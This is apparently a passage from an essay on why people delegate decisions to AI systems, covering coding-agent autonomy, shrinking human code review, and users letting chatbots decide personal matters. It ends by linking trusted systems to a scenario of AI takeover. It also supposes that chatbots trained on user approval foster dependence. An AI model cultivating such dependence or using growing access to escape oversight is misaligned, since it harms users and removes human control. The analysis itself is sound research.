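People have kept more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with a coding agent, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan. People who knew their subject well delegated more per instruction, with the agent typically taking 12 actions after an expert's instruction and five after a novice's.

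In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. An automated check, instead of the user, now reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In October the company announced it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. They paid more attention to larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

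Users can take these decisions back by pressing a couple of keys to return to approving each step, but they may not want to. Among business customers who adopted the automatic mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. Some of that difference probably reflects who chose to use it, but if the mode itself gives an advantage of this size, it would be expensive for one company to go back alone.

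OpenAI's staff hand research work to AI agents, whose performance varies so much between tasks that the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls it a "jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of models, but in only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

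These percentages measure success at delegated tasks, not the share of research that OpenAI delegates. People still had to help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If a project consisted of five such tasks and success at each was independent, agents would finish it unaided about 2% of the time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

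### What happened to human review under an output target

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed within twelve months. He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the share later reversed did not rise.

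AI may not explain all of this increase. When He et al. compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for a rise of about 50%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so its cause is unclear.

As the company's output grew, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company was making 3.1 times as many changes by the end, so people were still reviewing about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11 ≈ 9).

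The steady share of reversals is good news, but it doesn't include faults that nobody noticed, and people were examining a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but couldn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

This is the closest real case to the two insurance firms that dropped human review. But the direct pressure came from a manager's target, which a company with no rivals could also set. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, and grew as each developer used AI more. Review changed because the amount of work to check tripled while the number of developers reviewing it grew by only half.

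### People who let a chatbot decide

Some people also hand over decisions about their own lives. In a study published in early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were giving up their own judgement, for example by sending a partner a message exactly as the chatbot had written it. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The risk was more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and it had grown over time. Users tended to rate conversations with this risk more highly than others.

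One in 1,000 is a low rate, but it would give a service with 100 million conversations a day up to 100,000 such cases daily. Competition among users can't explain these cases, since nobody falls behind a rival by deciding for themselves whether to end a relationship. Competition among chatbot companies might contribute, if they train their models on users' approval and users approve of being told what to do.

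### Pressure, trust or convenience?

People may be delegating more because their rivals do, because the systems have proved reliable, or because checking the systems' work is tedious. Delegation would rise in the same way in all three cases, so the table lists some comparisons that could distinguish between them.

| Comparison | If pressure from rivals is the reason | If earned trust is the reason | If convenience is the reason |
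|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with and without close rivals, using the same model | More delegation where rivals are close | Little difference | Little difference |
| The same companies before and after a better model | The largest rise where rivals are close | A rise everywhere once the model has proved itself | Little change |
| The same users before and after delegation becomes the default | Little change, since those under pressure had already switched | Little change, since those who trusted it had already switched | A large rise |
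| After an expensive mistake | Companies keep delegating unless their rivals stop too | Delegation falls until somebody fixes the fault | Delegation falls briefly and then recovers |

The most useful comparison would combine the first two rows. Suppose that companies without close rivals let an agent act without approval on 30% of decisions, and companies with close rivals on 50%. After both groups switch to a better model, the figures rise to 45% and 65%. Rivalry would then add 20 percentage points and the better model 15. If the companies with rivals had instead reached 80%, the better model would have had twice as much effect on them as on the others, and the increase could not be attributed to either cause alone.

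Companies sheltered from competition also differ from exposed ones in other ways. A regional water monopoly may be slow to delegate decisions to machines because it is badly managed or because a regulator forbids it. Researchers could control for some of these differences by following the same company before and after a rival entered its market. The study of German petrol stations used a related comparison.

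Anthropic's change of default in August would be a good test of whether people delegate to machines because it is convenient. Team subscribers got the automatic mode unless they had chosen otherwise, while large companies at first had to opt in. If both groups used the same models, and delegation jumped in the teams but hardly moved in the large companies, much of it probably depends on convenience.

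The evidence so far gives some support to both trust and convenience as reasons for delegating. Experts delegate more per instruction than novices do, and experienced users interrupt more often, which looks like trust combined with continued attention. Approving 97% of requests looks more like habit. Better models don't seem to be the only cause. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, with no jump when new models came out. At the software company, after each of three new models came out, developers who used AI didn't clearly gain more than colleagues who didn't, but this comparison is weak because so few developers were still working without AI by then.

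None of these studies measured competition between companies, so they can't show how much of the delegation competition causes. Two cases give a little evidence on whether companies with rivals can return to human staff. McDonald's ended a trial of automated order-taking at more than 100 American drive-throughs in 2024. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts after a voice bot failed to reduce the work as much as the bank had expected. Both companies could go back cheaply because the systems had worked badly and the staff were still available. The competition view is about systems that work well, and few companies have had such systems long enough to lose the people who could take over again.

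If trust turns out to explain most of the rise, capability is driving it. People would be handing over decisions because the systems had become better at making them, and would do so even without rivals. This differs somewhat from the capability view, in which a system overpowers people. But it could lead to that outcome if companies kept giving trusted systems more access, until one system was in the position of Yudkowsky and Soares's clerk at the vault.
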